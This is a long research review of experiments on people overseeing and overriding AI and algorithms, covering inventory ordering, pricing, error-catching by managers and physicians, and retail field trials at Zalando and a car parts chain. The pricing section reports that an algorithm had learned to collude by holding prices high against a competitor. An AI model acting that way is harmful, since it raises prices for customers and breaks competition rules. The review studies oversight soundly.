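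Participants worked in three ways. In one, they saw the recommendation of a standard ordering formula and decided for themselves. The formula estimates demand from past data, sets a target for total stock and subtracts what is on hand or on order. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and its reasons before deciding. In the third, the language model placed the orders and participants could send it written guidance every four periods. Each of the 69 participants was due to play three games, each with a different product and way of working, paired at random. Some did not finish, which left 187 completed games. Baek and colleagues also ran the formula and the language model on the same three products without human involvement.

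| Who decides | Advice or guidance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula | 0.466 |
| Language model | Formula | 0.482 |
| Person | Formula and language model | 0.534 |
| Language model | Formula, plus a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who had the final say over the language model's advice did better than the model alone and better than people who had only the formula. Both differences were statistically significant, and Baek and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance. This is synergy, though "people alone" here means people with a formula. The model alone and people with the formula performed almost equally well, which is a favourable starting point for synergy.

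Periodic guidance brought no such benefit, and the guided model scored slightly below the unguided one, though the gap is small relative to the uncertainty. A participant who noticed a problem might have to wait up to four periods to mention it, and the model then had to turn a remark such as "make more generous orders" into a quantity. Baek and colleagues accept that better models or more frequent guidance could narrow or even reverse the difference between having people guide the model and having them make the decisions.

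### How many individuals benefited

A group of people using AI can score higher on average than either the people or the AI alone, even if no individual achieves synergy. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the people score 40 alone and the other half score 60. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the group averages 55. That is higher than the 50 that the AI and the average person each score alone, but nobody has beaten both the AI and their own solo score.

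To rule this out, one would need to know how the same person does on the same game with and without the AI. That is impossible here, since nobody can play a game afresh after seeing how demand turns out. Baek and colleagues proved that comparing different people still gives a minimum. Let a be the better of a person's score without the language model and the model's own score, and let b be the person's score with the model's advice. Let F<sub>a</sub>(t) and F<sub>b</sub>(t) be the shares of people for whom a and b are no higher than t. Then, for any t,

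share of people with b > a ≥ F<sub>a</sub>(t) − F<sub>b</sub>(t)

If 70% of people have an a of 0.5 or less, but only 40% have a b of 0.5 or less, then at least 30% must have moved from 0.5 or less to above 0.5. The threshold t with the largest gap between the two percentages gives the highest minimum.

The estimated minimum share of people who gained was 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9% for the three products. These figures ignore people who lost. For the product with the 30.2% minimum, the average individual effect was slightly negative (−0.012, with an interval that includes zero), so some people's losses seem to have offset others' gains. Searching for the largest gap between the two sets of scores also picks up noise. With about 21 people in each group, the expected largest gap is perhaps 10 to 20 points even if both sets come from the same distribution. The 60.5% is well above that range, but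 the other two figures are less convincing, and "at least 30%" is probably too confident as a general summary.

### Why people helped, and whether they still would

Participants changed the language model's orders most often just after demand jumped. When the product was a blazer, they ordered less than the model's recommendation in summer and more as autumn approached.

The clearest case was a pair of trousers for which a quarter of orders never arrived. The formula kept counting the lost orders as stock on its way, so the orders it recommended were too small. In a separate test without people, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. The language model inferred that several shipments were lost, reduced the figure to 390 and ordered 210 more units. But the model did not always detect lost shipments, and in the trousers game participants often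 corrected it by ordering more than it recommended.

In all of these cases, participants had no private information. They saw the same numbers, dates and product descriptions as the model and used the same kind of reasoning, but they did not make all the same mistakes. A better model could therefore take over much of what they did. Baek and colleagues mainly used Gemini 3 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model well behind the best of late 2026. Even the small models they tried varied widely in how well they coped with lost orders. On real products with unreliable deliveries and a high margin relative to storage costs, Gemini 3 Flash with the formula scored 0.578 and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.274, so a person supervising GPT-5 Mini would have had much more to correct.

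The participants were volunteers in a classroom, and their results had no effect on their grades. Experienced planners might have done better, or they might have relied on habits suited to other products. The experiment is good evidence that people can improve on an AI's decisions in a realistic ordering task, but it can't show how long that advantage will last as models improve.

### Letting people override a pricing algorithm

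Managers often ask for the right to override an algorithm before they agree to use it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested how that right affects adoption and results. They recruited 300 participants and paired them as competing sellers of an identical product. In each round, 60 simulated customers were willing to pay up to 4. They bought from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices matched. Each participant played five games of many rounds, with a new opponent in each game.

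The algorithm had learned to collude by keeping prices high instead of competing. It charges 4 as long as both sellers do. If the other seller charges less, it drops to 1 and returns to 4 only after both sellers have charged 1 in the same round. When both charge 4, each earns 120 per round. A seller who undercuts the algorithm by charging 3 earns 180 in that round and 30 in the next, when both charge 1. That totals 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4. Participants played practice games against the algorithm and saw figures on its past profits.

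One group set prices without the algorithm. A second group could let the algorithm set every price for a whole game. The third could choose to see the algorithm's recommended prices and override any of them.

| | Share adopting the algorithm | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | n/a | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
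| Advice with the right to override | 82% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

The right to override the algorithm raised adoption by 29 percentage points, which fits earlier findings that people are more willing to use an algorithm they can correct. But by the last game, sellers with this right charged the least, and sellers without an algorithm charged the most. Production cost nothing, so the prices imply average profits per seller of about 67 per round with the right to override, 82 when full delegation was optional and 94 without an algorithm. Two sellers who both delegated fully earned 120.

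When participants could override the algorithm, they accepted a recommended price of 4 only 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game. Each time a seller undercut that price, the algorithm recommended charging 1. Participants often charged more than 1 instead, apparently to restore high prices. This prolonged the low-price phase, which under the algorithm's rule could not end until both sellers charged 1 in the same round. One such phase lasted 21 rounds. A seller who partly followed the strategy could therefore do worse than one who ignored it.

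Full delegation failed for a different reason. Many participants declined to delegate, and about a third of those who faced an algorithm kept undercutting it, although this cost them money. Normann and colleagues attribute this to a wish to beat the opponent. Sellers who had delegated earned 21 per round against opponents who did this and 90 against those who did not. The share of participants who delegated fell over the five games.

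The overrides reduced the sellers' profits, but customers paid less, which a competition authority would welcome. For a company, the number of managers who use a system is a poor measure of its success, because the option to override it, which makes managers willing to use it, can also undo its benefits. The game had two sellers, one product and an unchanging algorithm, so the size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to real markets.

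### Incentives, private information and long exposure

All 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online studies. Berger and colleagues found that participants were paid for good performance in 141 comparisons and had no incentive in 88, while the papers behind the other 141 didn't mention incentives. Someone whose bonus depends on the forecast may check it more carefully than an online worker paid a flat fee. But a company's incentives can also make people worse reviewers, so realistic incentives could move the results in either direction.

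Researchers usually give the person and the AI the same material, because otherwise the comparison would seem unfair. Without private information, people probably look less useful than they are. The house price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues is an exception. People saw a photograph that the model lacked, and they improved the model's estimates. But the experimenter decides how reliable such information is, while a real planner has to tell useful news from rumour.

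Participants in these experiments had little time to get used to the AI. Of the 370 comparisons, 332 came from studies with a single session, and the median participant made 30 decisions, all on one task with no other work to do. A planner who sees forecasts from the same model every week for three years could learn which products it gets wrong, but could also stop checking its forecasts.

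## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors an AI system has made, so researchers can't measure what share of them reviewers catch. They instead plant errors in some outputs whose right answers they know, then measure the share of wrong outputs that people correct (d) and the share of right outputs that they reject (f). These two rates determine whether review is worthwhile. The method is somewhat unrealistic. In several of the experiments below, 30% to 40% of the outputs were wrong, and few companies would keep using a system that bad. People tend to miss rare errors, so reviewers may catch a smaller share when they check a good system.

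### Managers checking budgets and data analyses

The best evidence from business comes from a preliminary paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). HR and finance managers each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. Of the 813 managers in the analysis, 713 submitted their reviews. Managers who believed that an AI tool had written the documents caught 41% of the errors. Of the passages they flagged, 70% were errors, so they raised about 18 false alarms for every 41 errors they caught.

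The time limit must explain some of the misses, but the errors were not all subtle. According to the website The State of Brand, managers missed that a budget document promised lower costs while the attached spreadsheet showed costs rising, and that an entry-level job description called for more than ten years of experience.

Managers also had little idea how well they had done. Wiles and colleagues offered them an extra review that earned them money if they had caught less than half of the errors and cost them money if they had caught most of them. In the comparison group, 58% chose correctly, little better than chance. When the extra review was free, 98% asked for it.

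The experiment mainly tested whether it matters what people call the AI. Some managers read that an "AI employee" had written the documents, and others that a human employee had. On average, neither label changed how many errors they caught. Among managers whose companies already list AI agents on the organisation chart, the "AI employee" label lowered the share of errors caught by about 7 percentage points, from 37%. This subgroup was central to the researchers' theory, but it contained less than a quarter of the surveyed managers, and the estimate is imprecise. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by members of the research team, reports "18% fewer errors" without saying that the effect appeared only in a subgroup.

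Checking an AI's analysis is harder than checking a budget, because the flaw may be in the method. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI analyses of a television company's sales. Participants read a plain-language account of each method and its results, but not the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

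They still didn't catch any of the flaws consistently, and they were better at spotting visible errors than omissions. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In another, it looked for the causes of sudden sales peaks without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although spotting it takes only basic marketing knowledge. Nobody noticed that the AI had considered only levels of advertising and other activity that the company had tried before.

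The study had only ten participants, so the percentages mean little. The AI model was from 2024, and newer ones may avoid these mistakes. But the participants had warnings, a reason to look for errors and relevant experience, so overconfidence in the AI can't be the whole explanation. Virk and Liu think people struggle to apply what they know about marketing to an unfamiliar technical method.

### Doctors with a failing AI

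*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial of whether reviewers notice when a system that used to work stops working. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions described an AI that had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

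The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so they accepted 42% of its errors. In the first block they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In the other three blocks they beat the AI but did worse than physicians working without it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, the number rose to 18.

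Older experiments with mammograms found similar lapses. In work from 2004 cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions, which were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were correct 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively.

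Professionals can also give AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists did this, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both may be based on the same image.

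These experiments are only indirect evidence about business analytics. A physician in the heart sound trial judged one recording at a time, with two possible answers and almost no other information. A demand planner can look at last year's sales, call a customer, and find out within weeks whether the forecast was right. The AI's accuracy also fell much faster in the trial than in most failures at work. On the other hand, the physicians worked in a quiet room on a single task, while a planner may have to approve 500 forecasts in a morning amid noise and other work. The trial is most useful for showing that people who check cases one by one may not notice a change in the overall error rate. It is a poor guide to what share of bad forecasts a planner would catch.

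### Less checking when the AI seems reliable

Research on automation going back to the 1990s found that operators check a system less as it fails less often, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). This may be laziness, but it can also be a sensible use of time. A model in *Counting the Bandages* helps to tell the two apart. If an error is present, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it. Let q be the share of drafts that the reviewer believes contain an error, and q† the share below which checking costs more than it saves. The best checking time is then

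κ × ln(q / q†)

as long as q is above q†. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and a missed one costs ten hours. Then q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer knows this, the best choice is to check each draft for about 12 minutes, after which 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. If the AI improves so that only 1% are wrong, the reviewer should cut checking to less than a minute, and the share going out with an error stays at 0.85%. The better AI has saved time without improving the finished work.

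If the reviewer wrongly believes the AI has improved, checking time falls by the same 11 or 12 minutes, so the two reviewers look equally efficient on a timesheet. But 8.5% of this reviewer's drafts go out with an error.

*Counting the Bandages* tested part of this with an AI reviewer, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When they gave the true rate, it let none through. The experiment used one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't measure how people behave. But the physicians in the heart sound trial also had an accuracy figure that was far too high.

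### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer should have something to compare it with. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted literature reviews, cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance on AI. People liked these measures less than interfaces that demanded little effort.

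Half of the physicians in the heart sound trial had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Over the whole trial, this group did no better than the other, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to catch more errors. In the last block, it was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people per group, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it is a good reason not to rely on deciding first as a safeguard.

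The physicians' first answers did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, so the physicians still heard the murmurs about as well as before. They then gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made the physicians doubt themselves.

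Recording reviewers' first answers may help the company more than it helps the reviewers. Suppose a physician working unaided is right 75% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree on 30% of cases. If the AI's accuracy drops to zero, they will disagree on 75%. A running count of disagreements between the AI and the first answers would reveal the failure even if physicians always changed their answers to match the AI's.

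### Explanations and marked errors

Adding explanations to the AI's advice is a popular remedy, but on average it improves task performance only slightly beyond the advice alone. This finding comes from Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pooled results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI), all involving a choice between set options. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

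The layout of an explanation can affect whether reviewers catch errors. Virk and Liu repeated their survey with 18 new participants and split the AI's explanation into separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested just one price, compared with five of ten in the original survey. Only four of the nine who also saw alternatives to each step noticed. On some other tasks, though, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. With groups this small, it is hard to say whether alternatives help.

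The largest effect comes from an experiment in which the system marked its own errors. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, asked 90 people with data-related jobs to rate ten statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were false. In one, an AI had not filtered by age, so it gave the figure for all customers as the figure for those aged 45 to 70. Participants saw the statements alone, with program code, or with a panel listing the steps of the analysis. For false statements, the panel marked the inconsistency in red. Each session took about 24 minutes.

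| What participants saw | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement and code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement and steps, errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements had nothing to check them against, and rated the false ones slightly higher than the true ones. Seeing code helped, even though about half of those who saw it were beginners or had never programmed. On average, though, they were still undecided about the false statements. People who saw the red marks clearly rejected the false statements.

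However, Law and colleagues decided what to mark, so the marks were always right. The experiment shows that people believe a correct warning, not that they can find an error themselves. A real checking system would miss some errors and present them with a tidy list of steps. In a companion experiment where every statement was true, adding the steps raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. If the steps have the same effect on missed errors, they would make those errors more convincing.

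AI checkers can already find many errors, but they miss some of the same kinds that people miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Using several checkers looks worthwhile, but Litvak did not count false alarms, which could take up much of a reviewer's time.

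Some tools make checking faster without making it better. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers, 70% of which were correct, against a source document. They worked 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations faster when software supplied supporting information than when they had only the PDF, with no sign of lower overall accuracy. The time saved is still a gain for a company that pays for every minute of review. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, though everyone saw the same share of correct ones.

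### Confidence scores, feedback and planted tests

Confidence scores brought no significant benefit on average in the 2024 meta-analysis. They can make high-confidence errors harder to catch if people hurry through the cases with high scores, as they did in the fact-checking experiment. An overall accuracy figure, such as the physicians' 96%, is cruder than a score for each case because it doesn't show how reliable the AI is on a particular case, and it goes out of date as soon as the system changes.

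Feedback on outcomes could correct an outdated accuracy figure. If the AI had really been right 96% of the time, the chance of four or more errors in ten cases would have been less than 1 in 2,000, so anyone who knew the true diagnoses and kept count would have had good reason to be suspicious after the second block. But individual reviewers may not keep count. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which doctors relied heavily on an AI even after seeing results that should have made them doubt it. Together with the weak evidence on feedback from Berger and colleagues, this suggests that a company should compare outputs with outcomes centrally rather than expect each reviewer to do it from memory. Schlicker and colleagues also recommend monitoring by hospitals and developers, who see many more cases than any one physician.

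*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the heart sound trial, advises executives to plant errors in their own reviewers' work and measure how many the reviewers catch. Neely offers no data on whether such tests make reviewers more careful. But the tests are hard to replace as a way of measuring review, because managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues were so bad at judging their own performance.

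The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 64%. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. The company must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

Making planted errors realistic is harder. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, found that AI review systems did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Human reviewers may do the same. Detection rates also vary by type of error. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught 89% of wrong figures copied from another company in the same brief, where the duplicate revealed the error, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds. A company could make its tests more realistic by planting errors that its system has actually made, including omissions. Even then, reviewers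 who catch known types of error may miss new ones.

### Whether long use of AI erodes the skill to check it

Many people worry that review will get worse over time even if it works at first. People who leave a task to AI get less practice, lose some of their skill at it, and then can't recognise the AI's wrong answers. For example, a planner who has not made a forecast in three years may no longer notice when a number is too high.

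There is some evidence for the loss of skill. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, a trade press article, reports on a study of 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors' detection rate was about six percentage points lower after they had got used to working with AI. But the study was observational, and the number of procedures had also risen, so tiredness may explain the drop instead.

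Evidence is mixed on whether weaker unaided skill leads to worse checking. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced and inexperienced readers did about equally well when the AI was right, but experienced readers were more than twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong. This fits the idea that checking depends on skill. In the heart sound trial, however, neither experience nor self-assessed skill affected the results. Both studies compared different people, but the concern is how the same person's checking changes over the years.

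None of these studies followed reviewers to see whether they caught fewer AI errors after long use, so that part of the argument is still conjecture, as is applying it to business. A company could test it by having the same planners make some forecasts without AI each year and look for a new set of planted errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making people decide first might preserve their skills even where it doesn't improve their immediate decisions, but they did not test this.

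## Field experiments in retail stocking, forecasting and pricing

Planted errors can show how many mistakes reviewers catch, but not whether managers' overrides make money. Sales figures alone can't show that either, because a buyer who steps in mostly when a product is doing badly will have poor results even if every override helps. Comparing managers with each other has a similar weakness. In a pilot at the fashion chain Zara, managers who followed an algorithm's clearance prices raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, according to IESE Insight. If managers chose whether to follow the algorithm, those who did may also have differed from the others in skill or in the stock they had to clear.

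A company can get round this problem by letting managers propose overrides as usual and then blocking some of them at random. Managers wanted to change the products in both groups, for the same mix of good and bad reasons. If the products with accepted overrides earn more than those with blocked ones, by more than chance would explain, the overrides raised earnings. The blocked group shows what would have happened without the overrides, which researchers can't observe when they have only company records, as in the observational study of a car parts retailer in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*.

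### Old and new car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power...* (2020) reports an experiment at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The fullest account of the set-up is *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, published by George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer. An algorithm forecast demand for each product in each store, using data such as local car registrations, weather and product histories, and flagged weak products for removal. The company's buyers vetoed more than half of the algorithm's choices. For 12 months, the company honoured the vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products and had to be long because a typical part sells through its stock only about once a year.

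Honouring the vetoes reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline, and the vetoes lost money on those.

Interviews suggested that the buyers learned about demand for new parts from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its replacement parts go through a dealership, which gets them from the original manufacturer. An independent retailer may therefore have almost no sales history for a recent model's parts, even though the manufacturer already knows how many units dealers are ordering. Buyers talk to these suppliers all the time, but the algorithm had no access to the conversations. A retailer that persuaded suppliers to share dealers' orders could add them to its data.

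For older parts, the retailer's own sales history probably contained most of what a buyer could know. Laboratory experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues offer one explanation of why people override anyway. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (*Management Science*, 2025), people tend to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they know anything useful. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 100 sales, a buyer expects 140, and the buyer always settles on 120. That is too low if the 140 comes from a reliable supplier's tip, and probably too high if it is a hunch. Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses helped them distinguish the two situations. A buyer with only a veto can't average the two forecasts, but one who treats hunches like tips would produce the same pattern of good overrides on new parts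 and bad ones on old parts.

If that pattern is stable, the retailer could have beaten both policies by honouring vetoes only for new products.

### Letting merchants change the forecast

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested a different role for people at a US car parts chain, which may be the same company. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. This raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone.

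Overrides lost money in one experiment and made money in the other, though both were in the same trade. One possible reason is that a merchant who changes a forecast contributes knowledge about demand and leaves the stocking calculation to the algorithm, while a buyer who vetoes a removal takes over the calculation as well. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

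The second experiment also measured accuracy. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The change therefore reduces the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). Merchants have to correct enough of the algorithm's errors to outweigh the noise they add, so even a merchant with real information can make the forecast worse. The merchants in this study met the condition. In the paper's web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues estimate that the merchants added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130. On average, they cut the mean squared error for new products by 61% and barely changed it for established ones.

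The 10% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 66% of the total profit gain, and the top 20% accounted for 97%. Changes to some low-margin products lost money. Yet merchants changed about four in five forecasts for established products whether the margin was high or low, and much of that work therefore brought no measurable return. These results support choosing which cases to review by how much money is at stake.

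Accuracy and profit also did not always rise together. For products from large suppliers, merchants raised profit without a significant gain in accuracy. In a bakery study by Fahse and colleagues, summarised in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but sales fell. A retailer that judges overrides only by forecast error could therefore block profitable ones.

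### Two experiments at Zalando

Algorithms price the vast majority of products at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. A model forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then picks the discount that should earn the most profit, subject to a revenue target and to limits such as a maximum weekly price change. Category managers, who specialise in a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the result, but only by lowering the price. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024) that overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

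The first experiment included only the half of overrides that looked worst in Zalando's own forecasts, to limit the risk to the business. It ran for 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. Zalando put similar products in the same group, because a customer who finds no discount on one pair of boots may buy a similar pair instead, which would distort the comparison. Category managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking their overrides raised prices by roughly a third. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%.

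The 237% increase could mean that a profit of €100 became €337, or that a loss of €100 became a profit of €137. This is because Huelden and colleagues divided the gain from blocking overrides by an estimate of what the products would have earned with the overrides in place, ignoring the estimate's sign. They calculated that estimate by adding the products' profit before the experiment to the change in profit among similar products whose overrides went ahead.

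The second is more likely. When Huelden and colleagues split the products into two halves by predicted quality, one half was on course for a profit and the other for a loss. If the loss was in the half with the worse predictions, the published figures imply a loss on the products as a whole. Percentage changes can also be very large when the baseline is near zero. Blocking overrides raised profit by 477% in the better half and 144% in the worse half, even though the gain in euros was 58% smaller in the better half. The 237% applies only to overrides already expected to do badly, so it is not an estimate of what Zalando would gain by banning all overrides.

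The second experiment came closer to testing a ban on overrides. For 13 days, Zalando blocked every override on a random part of its assortment, about 650,000 products in eight countries. Across the whole assortment, profit did not change significantly. The table gives the effects on the products that managers had tried to override.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
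| First experiment: the half with the worst predictions | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 13% fall in profit has a 95% interval of roughly −29% to +4%, so the result is consistent with a substantial loss from blocking every override but only a small gain. Blocking the better half clearly cost money, which is good evidence that some of the managers' overrides were valuable even with a mature algorithm.

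The evidence on the worse half is less consistent. Both experiments blocked overrides from the bottom half of the ranking, but profit rose by 237% in the first and by a statistically insignificant 11% in the second. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to a smaller sample. Sample size can't fully explain the gap between the two results, because the interval around the 11% runs only from about −9% to +30%. The different baselines must account for some of the gap. The blocked discounts were also deeper in the first experiment, where blocking raised prices about twice as much. Poor overrides can evidently be very costly, but a company should not expect blocking them to regularly raise profit by as much as it did in the first experiment.

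### How the filter ranks overrides

Huelden and colleagues propose using the ranking as a permanent filter. It works as follows:

1. The demand model predicts sales at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price.
2. These predictions give an expected profit margin for each price.
3. The filter subtracts the margin at the algorithm's price from the margin at the manager's price.
4. It ranks all proposed overrides by this difference and blocks those below a cut-off.

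For example, suppose a manager wants deeper discounts on a coat and a pair of sandals, each with a predicted margin of €1,000 at the algorithm's price. At the manager's prices, the predicted margin falls to €950 for the coat and €600 for the sandals. The manager would need to know something worth more than €50 to justify the coat discount and more than €400 to justify the sandals discount, so the filter blocks the sandals discount first.

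The filter's model lacks the manager's private information, so the filter estimates how much that information would have to be worth to justify the override, and assumes that very large amounts are rare. The weakness is that an override based on truly surprising news will score very poorly. A manager who hears that a style is about to go out of fashion might be right to cut its price by half, but the filter would probably block the cut.

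Some overrides are better than the algorithm's price even according to the algorithm's own forecasts. This can happen because the optimiser has limits, such as a cap on how much it may change a price in a week. The cap can stop it from choosing a deep discount that its forecast favours, but a manager can still choose one. Huelden and colleagues believe that this explains much of the difference between good and bad overrides. If they are right, managers helped partly because they were allowed to exceed the limits, and Zalando could get some of the same benefit by loosening them. But the limits exist because forecasts become unreliable far from familiar prices. If a manager independently arrives at the same deep discount, that is some evidence that the forecast is sound.

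Neither experiment ran the filter as a complete policy, with good overrides going through and bad ones blocked, so its benefit is inferred from separate results for each half. A company that adopted the filter should still let a few low-ranked overrides through at random to find out whether it has started to block good ones.

### One discount for every country

Category managers at Zalando always propose the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate discount for each country. Managers use a single discount to save work, since the average category contains about 39,000 products.

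A discount can be right for one country and still lose money. In an invented example, a jacket costs Zalando €50 and sells for €100, so a 30% discount cuts the profit per jacket from €50 to €20.

| | Jackets sold at full price | Profit | Jackets sold at 30% off | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 10 | €500 | 60 | €1,200 |
| Sweden | 50 | €2,500 | 70 | €1,400 |
| Both | 60 | €3,000 | 130 | €2,600 |

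A manager who notices that the jacket isn't selling in Spain is right to want a discount there, but applying the discount in both countries loses €400. With a discount only in Spain, profit would be €3,700.

Prices varied more between countries once Zalando blocked the overrides, as this explanation predicts. But blocking also removed deep discounts, and the experiments did not separate the two effects. To separate them, Zalando would have to let managers choose discounts by country for a random set of products. If uniform pricing is the main problem, this change would avoid most of the damage while still using the managers' knowledge of fashion.

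Zalando has since changed the managers' role in sales campaigns such as Black Friday. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a system that chooses each product's discount to maximise

long-term profit + α × revenue during the event

Staff see the predicted results for several values of α and pick one. A higher α means deeper discounts and more revenue now, but less profit later. By choosing α, staff decide how much the company values immediate revenue, and the system applies that judgment to hundreds of thousands of products.

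In 23 randomised tests in 12 countries during 2023 and 2024, Zalando's new system earned 6% more profit (95% interval 0.8% to 11%) than its old process, in which staff manually modified an algorithm's discounts. Revenue did not change significantly. However, Zalando had also replaced weekly forecasts with daily ones and made profit an explicit goal, so the 6% is the effect of the whole redesign, and the share due to removing the manual changes is unknown.

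### New products and distant forecasts

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, varied the amount of human involvement instead of blocking overrides. They worked with a multinational consumer goods company that supplies a large Chinese online retailer. The forecasting process had six steps, including estimating how demand would divide between regions, balancing the supplier's forecast against the retailer's, and reviewing the final numbers. They randomly assigned 1,888 products to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. The system alone forecast demand for 873 products. For 746, forecasters could intervene in the two main steps, and for 269 they took part in all six. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience in online retail.

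The table gives the average forecast error as a percentage of actual demand. New products had been on sale for less than six months.

| Product and forecast period | No human involvement | Two steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |

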